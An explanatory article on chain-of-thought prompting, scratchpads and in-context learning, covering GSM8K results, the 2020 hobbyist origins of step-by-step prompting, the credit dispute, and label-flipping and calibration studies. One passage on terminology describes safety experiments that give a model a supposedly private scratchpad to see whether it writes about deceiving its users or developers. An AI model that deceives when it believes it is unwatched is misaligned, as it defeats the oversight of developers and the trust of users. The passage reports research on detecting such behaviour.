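# Chain-of-thought prompting, scratchpads and general prompting: how prompts draw out what language models can do

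## How a language model answers, and what a prompt can change

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It is one kind of prompting, which means choosing the text that a model starts from. A model often gets a question wrong when it must answer at once, but right when the wording changes or when it first writes some working. Hobbyists, alignment researchers and company laboratories each came across this between 2020 and 2022 and gave it different names. The best-known name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses "chain of thought" for a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language that leads to an answer. A scratchpad is similar but records the intermediate states of a procedure, such as the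 carried digits in a long addition. The general term "written reasoning" covers both.

### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The prompt is the sequence the model begins with, and the model answers a question by continuing that sequence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described a model as completing new instances of a task "simply by predicting what comes next".

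One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The tokens enter at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer transforms the output of the layer below it, and the top layer produces the probabilities. Each model has a fixed number of layers and uses all of them for every question. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and the largest has 96, and the largest uses all 96 whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or a long division problem.

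The text, however, can grow. After each forward pass, a program picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. A thirty-token answer therefore takes thirty passes. In the standard design, only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where all the layers can work on it again. Writing out steps thus adds sequential computation, which matters because a single pass can compute only a limited amount.

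The layers contain weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a large body of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Brown and colleagues. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable replies. It makes a model much more likely to treat "name three rivers" as a request, whereas a model that has only been pretrained might continue the text with more quiz questions.

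Picking a token from the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the picks favor likely tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same text every time. At higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often, so the text varies more. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature zero when generating one solution to a problem and 0.7 when generating a hundred.

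### One problem, four prompts

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what a prompt can do by giving GPT-3 the same word problem with four different prompts. A juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out the number of blue golf balls, which is 4.

A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples, called demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Kojima and colleagues measured for each kind of prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The few-shot figures come from prompts with eight demonstrations.

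| Prompt | Text added to the juggler question | Output | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone (zero-shot) | An answer line that opens with "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) | 10.4% |
| Few-shot, answers only | A solved problem about tennis balls, giving only its answer, 11 | 8 (wrong) | 15.6% |
| Few-shot, worked steps | The same tennis problem with its working: two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | 16 / 2 = 8, then 8 / 2 = 4 (right) | 48.7% |
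| Zero-shot trigger phrase | An answer line that opens with "Let's think step by step" | The same two halvings in words, ending in 4 (right) | 40.7% |

The prompt with the question alone also includes the start of the answer line, which leads up to a number. The most likely next token is therefore a number, which leaves the model no room to work through the problem first. It answered 8, which is the correct result of only the first halving. The few-shot prompt whose examples give just the answers adds information about format (a question, then a short sentence with a number in it), and the model made the same mistake.

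The prompt with worked steps keeps the tennis problem and its answer and adds only the working between them. GPT-3 then wrote working in the same form for the juggler problem. It cannot have copied the arithmetic, because the tennis problem involves a multiplication and an addition, while the juggler problem needs two halvings. The trigger phrase contains no arithmetic, but using it required a second call to the model. Kojima and colleagues appended "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to what the model had written and ran the model again to get a number they could score.

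In both successful outputs, the model writes the 8 before it has to produce the 4, so the forward pass that produces the 4 only has to halve a number already in the text. In both failures, a single pass had to halve 16 twice to reach 4, and it produced 8, the result of halving once.

The weights are identical in all four cases and do not change. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot and few-shot use involve only forward passes. Wei and Zhou (2022) stressed in a Google blog post, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, that their method needed neither a large training set nor any change to the weights. The phrase "few-shot learning" can mislead, because the demonstrations have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

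The juggler problem proves little, since it is a single example that the researchers chose to make their point. The accuracy column is better evidence because it covers a whole benchmark. The team also used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling cannot explain the gap between 10.4% and 40.7%.

### GSM8K

Much of the early evidence on written reasoning comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems by human writers. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built it, with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution works out that she baked 8 dozen cookies, which is 96, so each person gets 6. The writers explained their solutions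 in their own words, partly because the team hoped that ordinary language would reveal something about what it called the "internal monologues" of language models.

The problems were hard for the models of 2021. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 could mimic the cadence of a correct solution but regularly made critical errors in logic. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results, naively by their own account, and estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10^16 parameters (weights), more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3. They also found that a model of 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned to write full solutions, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. So the benefit of writing out the working does not depend on prompting, and it showed up in fine-tuned models before chain-of-thought prompting was named.

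By January 2025 the leading models scored around 95% on GSM8K, without needing 10^16 parameters. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that about 5% of the questions were faulty, for instance because they contradicted themselves. Some developers had by then stopped reporting the score. A benchmark in this condition is usually called saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the top models, and they found it in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. The GSM8K questions that the strongest models still miss are mostly oddities. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI mentions one that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed in May 2026, which is something of a trick question that people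 get wrong too.

Accuracies such as those in the table therefore describe the models of 2022 and don't show how well current ones do arithmetic. The comparisons between prompts are still useful, because the weights stayed the same while the text changed. "Nearly solved" also refers to models that may write before they answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of up to 35 billion parameters. They wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. Under that restriction the models solved about a quarter of GSM8K. The restriction mattered far less for Qwen4-Max, a much stronger commercial model, which gained only about 6 points from written reasoning on a sample of 100 questions.

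### Default behaviour, prompted behaviour and latent ability

A score measures a model together with a prompt. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 in the table had at least four different accuracies on GSM8K, depending on the prompt, and it would be odd to call any one of them the true figure.

A model's default behaviour is what it writes when someone types the question and adds nothing. This has changed a great deal since 2022. When Ariel and colleagues gave 29 models GSM8K questions with no instruction about showing or hiding their working, practically every answer ran past 16 tokens. They note that the newest flagship models from three leading developers write reasoning unasked, and that users can no longer turn it off. Because models now do by default what once took a special prompt, adding "Let's think step by step" changes less.

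Latent ability is performance that a model does not show by default but could reach with some method of elicitation. Elicitation here means any way of drawing out an ability, including a better prompt, many samples with a rule for choosing among them, a tool such as a calculator, or further training. With the question-alone prompt as the default, the 2022 model scored 10.4% and had a latent ability of at least 48.7%. That figure is a lower bound because nobody has tried every prompt. Kojima and colleagues got 51.5% by putting the trigger phrase in front of the working in each of the eight demonstrations.

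The definition of latent ability becomes less clear when further training is involved. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of solved problems may teach it something it could not do before under any prompt, in which case the training created the ability rather than uncovering it. A claim about latent ability is therefore clear only if it specifies which methods are permitted. Reliable success under one prompt shows that the model has the ability, provided memorised answers and lucky guesses can be ruled out, but failure under one prompt may only mean that the prompt was poor. This is a problem for anyone testing whether a model can do something dangerous.

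This does not settle how the added words helped with the juggler problem. Kojima and colleagues thought that prompts reveal abilities, and wrote of capabilities "hidden inside" large models. A prompt may instead supply the ability, with demonstrations that teach the model a method it lacked. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. Or the prompt may help mainly by giving the model room to compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps.

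These accounts lead to different predictions. If prompts reveal abilities the model already has, a phrase with no information about the task should do nearly as well as a set of worked examples, and the scores of 40.7% for the phrase and 48.7% for the examples seem to support that view. If prompts supply something the model lacks, the content of the examples should matter a good deal, and the eight-point gap may be a sign that it matters somewhat. If prompts give the model room to compute, written steps should help only when they come before the answer. More than one account can be true of the same prompt. "Let's think step by step" might call up a habit of showing one's working that the model picked up from textbooks in pretraining, and the habit might help because each written step gives the model another pass through its layers.

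## How one practice came to have several names

By the time Kojima and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" in 2022, researchers had been training models to write out solutions for about five years, and players of a text adventure game had been prompting GPT-3 to do the same for almost two. These groups mostly worked separately and wanted the written steps for different purposes. Their names for the practice reflect those purposes and include rationale, inner monologue, factored cognition, scratchpad and chain of thought.

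### Trained rationales

The oldest line of work began in 2017 with *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. Ling and colleagues trained a network from scratch to solve algebraic word problems by writing a rationale, which is a worked explanation in ordinary language that leads to the answer. Cobbe and colleagues did something similar in 2021, but they fine-tuned GPT-3, which could already write fluent English, on the written solutions in GSM8K.

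In both projects the model learned to explain from a large set of examples that people had to write. Wei and colleagues later named this effort as a key limitation of the approach, since a good rationale is much harder to write than the question-and-answer pairs used in ordinary training.

### GPT-3 users in July 2020

In mid-2020, people outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 in two ways. OpenAI gave selected users access to its API. AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, offered GPT-3 under the name "Dragon".

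GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic and failed most multiplication problems when users asked for the answer outright. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who collected early experiments with the model, reports in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) that users of the game and the interface discovered in July 2020 that it could often solve these problems if they set up a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time.

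The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern's website, includes some of the first examples. On the video-game board of 4chan, an anonymous message forum, players got Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese fantasy series, to answer step by step, and Lilly, a character in the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, to work through arithmetic. In two Twitter posts dated 17 July 2020, KaryoKleptid used dialogues in AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 split problems into steps and follow set procedures, such as checking every possibility in turn. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) called the results on math problems impressive. Another user, blixt, reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

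The fiction probably helped. Gwern speculates that written-out working is so unusual in the training data that a model won't produce it unless a prompt steers it that way, and will instead guess the answer immediately and get it wrong. When a character is patiently explaining a sum to a visitor, written working is a natural continuation.

Gwern took the name "inner monologue" from the human habit of talking to oneself, and applied it to a family of techniques in which the steps come from a dialogue, an instruction, solved examples or fine-tuning. Gwern connected the name with a view about testing models, that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If GPT-3 could multiply while playing a wolf, then its earlier failures had been weak evidence that it couldn't multiply. Cobbe and colleagues also wrote of "internal monologues" in 2021, and a 2022 robotics paper was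 titled *Inner Monologue*. They may not have borrowed the phrase from Gwern, since the comparison with talking to oneself is obvious.

### Amplification and factored cognition

Zachary Robertson, another early user, came to the same discovery through AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment researchers had already proposed a method called amplification, associated with Paul Christiano, for questions too hard for a single person or model to answer reliably. The method splits a question into parts, gives the parts to several copies of a weaker system, and combines their answers.

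Robertson tried a toy version on GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. The task was to add up a list of numbers recursively, by taking the first number off the list and adding it to the sum of the rest, which is found in the same way. Robertson first asked GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, to describe how to do this in two steps. It explained the first step badly but recovered after further questions. Robertson then ran two instances of the model, one to pick out the first item of the list and the other to keep a running total. Together they reached the sum, although the second struggled with larger additions.

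It is hard to tell how much GPT-3 contributed to this. Robertson decided how to divide the work, carried results between two browser tabs, and twice had the game generate a new reply because the first was not an answer. Robertson disclosed all this, linked to the transcripts, and admitted almost quitting several times while looking for prompts that worked. One reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled reply that proposed counting the items first. Another suspected that the most shared demonstrations would be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see.

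Observations made in play usually have this problem. A genuine transcript shows that a model can produce a certain text at least once. The players had no reason to count the failures, which would have shown how often the dialogue worked, or to run the same problems without the dialogue, which would have shown whether it made the difference.

The research collective EleutherAI did both, in a blog post called *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*. Factored cognition, also an idea from alignment, means dividing difficult thinking into small tasks that separate workers, human or machine, can each finish without knowing the whole problem. Gwern lists EleutherAI among those who "rediscovered" inner monologue, after the hobbyists and before the academic groups, which puts this work between July 2020 and November 2021.

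EleutherAI wanted preliminary evidence that factored cognition would work with a real model. It chose arithmetic because examples are easy to generate and GPT-3 was bad at it. It avoided fixes specific to arithmetic, such as changing how numbers are split into tokens, because these would not carry over to the tasks people would want a general aligned AI system to perform. Using the same model and type of problem, it compared prompts whose ten demonstrations showed every step with prompts whose demonstrations gave only the answer. On the simplest expressions, showing the steps raised accuracy from about 15% to 66%.

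The post covers two procedures under one name. In the first, which later papers called a scratchpad, GPT-3 writes all its steps in one continuous text, so each step can draw on everything before it. EleutherAI justified this by comparing GPT-3 to people, most of whom can't do long calculations without pen and paper. In the second, one call to the model lists the smaller questions, and further calls answer them and combine the results. This is much closer to what alignment researchers meant by factored cognition.

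The related term "chaining" also dates from 2020, when Robertson listed it as part of "prompt engineering" in a set of slides, *GPT3*, and explained it as breaking questions up. In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu and colleagues used the word for linking several prompts together. The "chain" in chain of thought is instead a series of sentences within one answer.

### Prompt programming

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the first well-known paper to build on the hobbyists' work. Written steps were only part of the paper's subject. Reynolds and McDonell thought of a prompt as a program in natural language, which people could learn to write well by asking what kind of text a human author would continue in the desired way. They wanted better methods both to evaluate models properly and to get useful work out of them. They thought the usual few-shot prompts understated what GPT-3 could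 do, and they supported this with a small translation experiment.

Reynolds and McDonell's case for written steps followed from the same way of thinking. Human authors often do a lot of silent reasoning between one word and the next, and GPT-3 predicts text poorly in those places. They therefore designed prompts that made the model break a problem into parts before giving a verdict. They did this a year before chain-of-thought prompting got its name.

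Reynolds and McDonell wrote that little of the existing work was in formal papers, because users of AI Dungeon and of OpenAI's interface had mostly shared their techniques on blogs and social media. A complete list was not feasible, so they gave a short one. They credited Gwern, whose methods they already called prompt programming, and Arram Sabeti, who had written about how context affects the quality of GPT-3's prose. They also credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid for getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. They described their own paper as a synthesis and expansion of these explorations.

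### Scratchpad and chain of thought

In November 2021 Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which introduced the scratchpad. Their work grew out of research on teaching neural networks algorithms, procedures such as long addition or running a computer program in which a rule determines every step. The name refers to rough paper, not thought, and it suits work in which a researcher can check each line against the correct state of the procedure.

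Wei and colleagues released the first version of their paper on 28 January 2022. They combined rationales, which earlier work had used for training, with few-shot prompting, and presented each as a remedy for the other's weakness. Rationales improved reasoning, but collecting enough of them for training took a lot of work. Few-shot prompting needed only a few examples but did badly on problems that take several steps. A prompt containing eight demonstrations with handwritten reasoning avoided both problems.

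Wei and colleagues accepted that what the model writes for a mathematics problem could be called a solution, since it looks like one. They preferred "chain of thought" because it better conveyed the idea of imitating the step-by-step thinking by which a person arrives at an answer. Their second, more practical reason was that solutions and explanations usually come after the final answer. Text that follows an answer can't have influenced it. Research on explanations also aimed to make models easier to interpret, whereas for chain-of-thought prompting, they wrote, "interpretability is just a side effect".

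Wei and colleagues compared chains of thought to human thinking more strongly in the first version of their paper, from January 2022, than in the current one. The first version's abstract defines a chain of thought as short sentences that "mimic the reasoning process a person might have", and its introduction borrows from psychology the contrast between fast, intuitive "system 1" tasks and slow, deliberate "system 2" tasks. The current abstract defines it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps", and the introduction no longer includes the contrast from psychology. Even in the first version, they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

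| Name | Date | Who used it | Purpose | Prompting or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 2017 | Ling and colleagues | Solve algebra problems and explain the solutions | Training |
| Inner monologue | Practice from July 2020, Gwern's page from 2021 | GPT-3 and AI Dungeon users, Gwern | Find out what GPT-3 could do | Prompting at first, later both |
| Amplification | Summer 2020 | Zachary Robertson | Combine copies of GPT-3 to do more than one could | Prompting |
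| Factored cognition | Between July 2020 and November 2021 | EleutherAI | Test an idea from alignment on a real model | Prompting |
| Prompt programming | February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Develop general methods for writing prompts | Prompting |
| Scratchpad | November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Get networks to carry out algorithms | Both |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Get an unmodified model to solve multi-step problems | Prompting |

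### The dispute over credit

In April 2026 *The Atlantic* published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" by staff writer Alex Reisner. In Reisner's summary, AI companies claim that their chatbots can reason, "but the industry is just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. Reisner is making two claims, that the gamers came first and that the companies got the idea from them, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

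The gamers have a good claim to have been first. Gwern's account would be weak evidence by itself, because Gwern is an enthusiast who took part in the events and revised the page in later years. But KaryoKleptid's posts are dated, and Reynolds and McDonell described the same experiments in print within seven months, when there was no dispute over credit to influence them. The gamers got a general-purpose model to write out its steps by prompting alone about a year and a half before Wei and colleagues did. They did not invent written reasoning in language models, because Ling and colleagues had already trained a network to produce it in 2017.

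The first version of the chain-of-thought paper is open to criticism for how it credited earlier work. Wei and colleagues called their work "the first to use a prompting-based approach to show" that a large model can reason without any fine-tuning. They discussed the work of Cobbe and colleagues and of Nye and colleagues as the most closely related. The main text mentions neither the hobbyists nor EleutherAI, and it cites Reynolds and McDonell only on how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts and the choice of examples. The word "show" offers some defence of the claim, since a forum transcript is weak evidence. That defence is weaker against EleutherAI, which had run a comparison with an unmodified GPT-3 and reported the accuracies.

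EleutherAI had already tried the combination for which Wei and colleagues became known, putting written rationales into few-shot prompts for algebra word problems. Its dataset was partly derived from the one Ling and colleagues built. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI blamed noisy data and rationales that skipped the hard steps. So the method existed before January 2022, but nobody had yet published evidence that it worked on word problems.

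Wei and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and commonsense questions, with models of several sizes. Three people independently wrote the reasoning for the demonstrations, to check whether success depended on one author's style. The researchers also ran control prompts, including one that replaced the reasoning with dots and one that moved it after the answer. This evidence, which the 4chan threads lacked, allowed other researchers to treat the effect as established and to measure it.

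There is much less evidence for the charge of copying. Wei and colleagues knew of Reynolds and McDonell's paper, which credits the hobbyists, so they could have got the idea there. But they cite it on another point, which doesn't establish that they did. They could also have arrived at the method from the papers on rationales and few-shot prompting that they cite. Several groups found the effect within eighteen months of GPT-3's release, as one would expect if it was easy to discover. Calling it "just copying" also leaves out the later work of training models to reason at length, which AI Dungeon players could not have done.

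It is fair to credit the players with discovering that prompting could do this, and Reynolds and McDonell with recording it. EleutherAI ran an early controlled test on arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues showed how widely the method worked and how much it depended on model size. Wei and colleagues also gave it the name that stuck, chain-of-thought prompting, and many readers have assumed that they discovered it.

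### How the words have shifted

Most of the names are now used more broadly than they were at first. "Chain of thought" originally meant text that a user obtained by giving the model demonstrations. It now covers almost any text a model writes before its answer, including text that it writes because of training. The meaning of "inner monologue" widened in the same way. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, it was standard practice by 2023 to train on datasets that models had generated by this method.

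The meaning of "scratchpad" changed more. The word originally referred to written working, such as carried digits, but in safety experiments it often means a space where a model can write before it replies or acts. The prompt sometimes assures the model that nobody will read what it writes there. The experimenters want to see whether the model writes about deceiving its users or developers when the setting appears private. Readers therefore need to check which meaning applies in a given paper.

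Companies prefer "thinking" and "reasoning". Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a model called Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 that year with "thinking built in". People now speak of "non-thinking models" as a separate class. The text itself is often called a "reasoning trace", which suggests a record left by some process, though it may not be one. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group objected to this vocabulary in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes a milder version of the point, saying that the idea that AI can reason has never been more intuitive, but that intuitions can be wrong and the science is far from settled.

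"Reasoning effort", the newest of these terms, is a setting that controls how much a model writes before answering. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in 2026 that the setting is usually a piece of text, although earlier interfaces, which let developers set a budget of reasoning tokens, made the amount of reasoning look like a property of the sampling process. In GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, the setting is a line in the system prompt, the block of instructions before the user's message. The line for the lowest setting is "Reasoning: low". DwarfStar, software that runs DeepSeek's models, requests the highest setting with an instruction that permits "no shortcuts". Such text works because training has tied it to a certain amount of writing, whereas the players of 2020 had to find their own words for a model that nobody had trained to respond to them.

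## Wording and examples: telling the model which task to do

Most prompts have many reasonable continuations. Reynolds and McDonell describe a language model's probabilities as a distribution over the ways any person might have continued the text, not the ways one particular person would. If several kinds of writer could have written the prompt, the model may continue it as any of them would, including in ways the user did not want. Writing a good prompt largely means ruling out the unwanted continuations.

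Their example prompt begins "Translate French to English:" and then gives a French sentence. GPT-3 most often failed by adding another French sentence, which is plausible because a passage for translation often has more than one. A line break after the French makes an English translation more likely. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" also helps, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, although a French passage may contain quoted dialogue of its own. The safest layout puts "French:" before the original and "English:" on the line below, where hardly anything but a translation would fit.

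### Learning a task or locating it

Solved examples narrow the possibilities too, since after ten translated sentences the most likely continuation is an eleventh. Examples might also teach the model the task, which is how many readers understood the title of the GPT-3 paper, which calls language models "few-shot learners". Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 often doesn't learn the task from its prompt, and that examples mainly perform "task location", directing the model to one of the many tasks it learned in pretraining.

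Translation suits their argument because nobody could learn French from ten pairs of sentences. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Brown and colleagues had already acknowledged that translation must be learned in pretraining. They placed tasks on a spectrum and thought that GPT-3 was more likely to learn on the spot when the task was artificial, such as unscrambling words or using made-up words.

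Xie, Liang and Raghunathan (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical version of the idea. To predict a long document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt with examples, it infers what the examples have in common in the same way. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over possible tasks.

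The first factor is how the model would answer if it were doing a given task, and the second is how strongly the prompt points to that task. If examples only locate tasks, they work by changing the second factor, but if they teach, they also improve the first.

### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell tested their claim by having two of the smaller GPT-3 models translate French into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure that compares a machine's output with a human translation. BLEU takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the human version is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat", the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4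 and 1/3, and the score is about 54 out of 100. A nearly perfect translation can score far below 100, while a reply in French scores close to zero. Researchers normally calculate one score for a whole test set.

| Prompt | Examples | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported it | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported it | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
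| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon format | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon format | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon format | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The "masterful" prompt gives a French phrase, followed by the statement that a masterful French translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". It scored 32.9 on the larger model, and the plain colon format scored 33.3. Both beat OpenAI's format with ten examples, which scored 27.9. Adding the ten examples raised the score by 9 points in OpenAI's format but by only 0.1 in the colon format. The examples seem to have helped mainly where the layout left the task unclear.

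The errors support this explanation. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often wrote more French instead of translating, or left blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that the zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be similar with these cases removed, but they did not test this.

This is only one task, and it favours Reynolds and McDonell's view. OpenAI's score with 64 examples, 38.3, is higher than any zero-shot score in the table, and technical limits kept them from repeating that test. Their reproductions also scored below OpenAI's figures on the larger model, for reasons they could not determine, and they had to infer the models' sizes. The experiment shows that OpenAI's zero-shot score understated how well GPT-3 could translate, but it doesn't show that examples never teach a model anything.

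### Demonstrations with wrong labels

A better test is to keep the examples but make their answers wrong. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". Wrong labels should do little harm if the examples only identify the task as judging reviews, but they should mislead the model if it learns from the examples how to label a review.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with labels picked at random. It tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The twelve models the paper counts are six models with two scoring methods each.

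Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. With the usual scoring method, in which the model predicts the label from the text, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the correct set. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the researchers left out the labels or the texts, so that the prompt no longer showed pairs, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like, which answers were possible, and how to lay out a reply.

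Min and colleagues agreed with Reynolds and McDonell about task location, but disagreed that it makes examples unnecessary. They considered examples the least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do. They suspected that instructions work similarly, and cited a study by Webson and Pavlick in which irrelevant or misleading instructions did not hurt performance much.

Their averages hid large differences, however. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that on one hate speech dataset, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was up to 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for each additional 1% of labels that the researchers made wrong. Where wrong labels made little difference, the model was often hardly better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy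 to lose.

Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can follow a new rule, because they contain no rule. With two possible labels, about half are correct by chance. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped every label, so that good reviews counted as negative and bad ones as positive, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its normal accuracy, one that was confused by them would fall to about 50%, and one that followed the flipped rule would fall well below 50%.

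Flipping the labels barely affected small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a larger instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly gave the flipped answer. It is hard to explain this as the model recognizing a familiar task, since hardly any text in pretraining calls good reviews negative.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately. With random labels, the model could rely only on recognition. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the model could learn what each number meant only from the examples. Recognition worked even in models with 350 million parameters and hardly improved with model size or more examples, while learning improved with both. Given 16 examples, the largest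 GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with ordinary labels.

These results largely reconcile the two sides, because small models mostly recognise tasks and large ones can also pick up new rules. The models learned something modest, though, since a model that learns that "1" means a good review must already be able to tell good reviews from bad. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of recognition.

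Training matters as well as size. Lu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM never fell below guessing on flipped labels, whereas ordinary PaLM went as low as 31%. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning arbitrary labels, but it strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found something similar in newer small models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% on eight tasks with correct labels and 52.8% with flipped ones, so the flipped examples disrupted its answers but did not get it to follow the new rule consistently.

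Much stronger models still benefit from examples when the task is artificial. In a test from *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models track positions on a graph whose points are named after fruits. GPT-6.1-Terra, told to reply with a single fruit and with its reasoning turned off, passed 80% accuracy when given 32 examples. Worked solutions to hard problems can lower scores, as *From Harm to Help* (2025) found with reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

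### How order and format change the score

One example can be worse than none. In the translation experiment, a single example lowered the colon format's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had continued the example as if it were the start of a story, carrying its content into the translation. They called this contamination. Ten unrelated sentences in the prompt make it much clearer that only the pattern matters.

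Adding an example to a prompt can make a model worse at classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 topics, and a single example lowered its average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. They traced such drops to the model often repeating the example's label.

The order of the examples matters too. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and tried them in every order. One order gave 54.3% accuracy, close to chance, and another gave 93.4%. The model tended to predict labels that appeared often in the prompt, and was even more likely to predict labels near the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also tended to predict words that are common in ordinary text.

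Even when its answers were poor, the model could often tell good reviews from bad, because the prompt had only shifted all the probabilities toward one label. To measure the shift, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". In one case the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", dividing 60 by 61.8 gives 0.97 and dividing 40 by 38.2 gives 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points without changing the model's weights.

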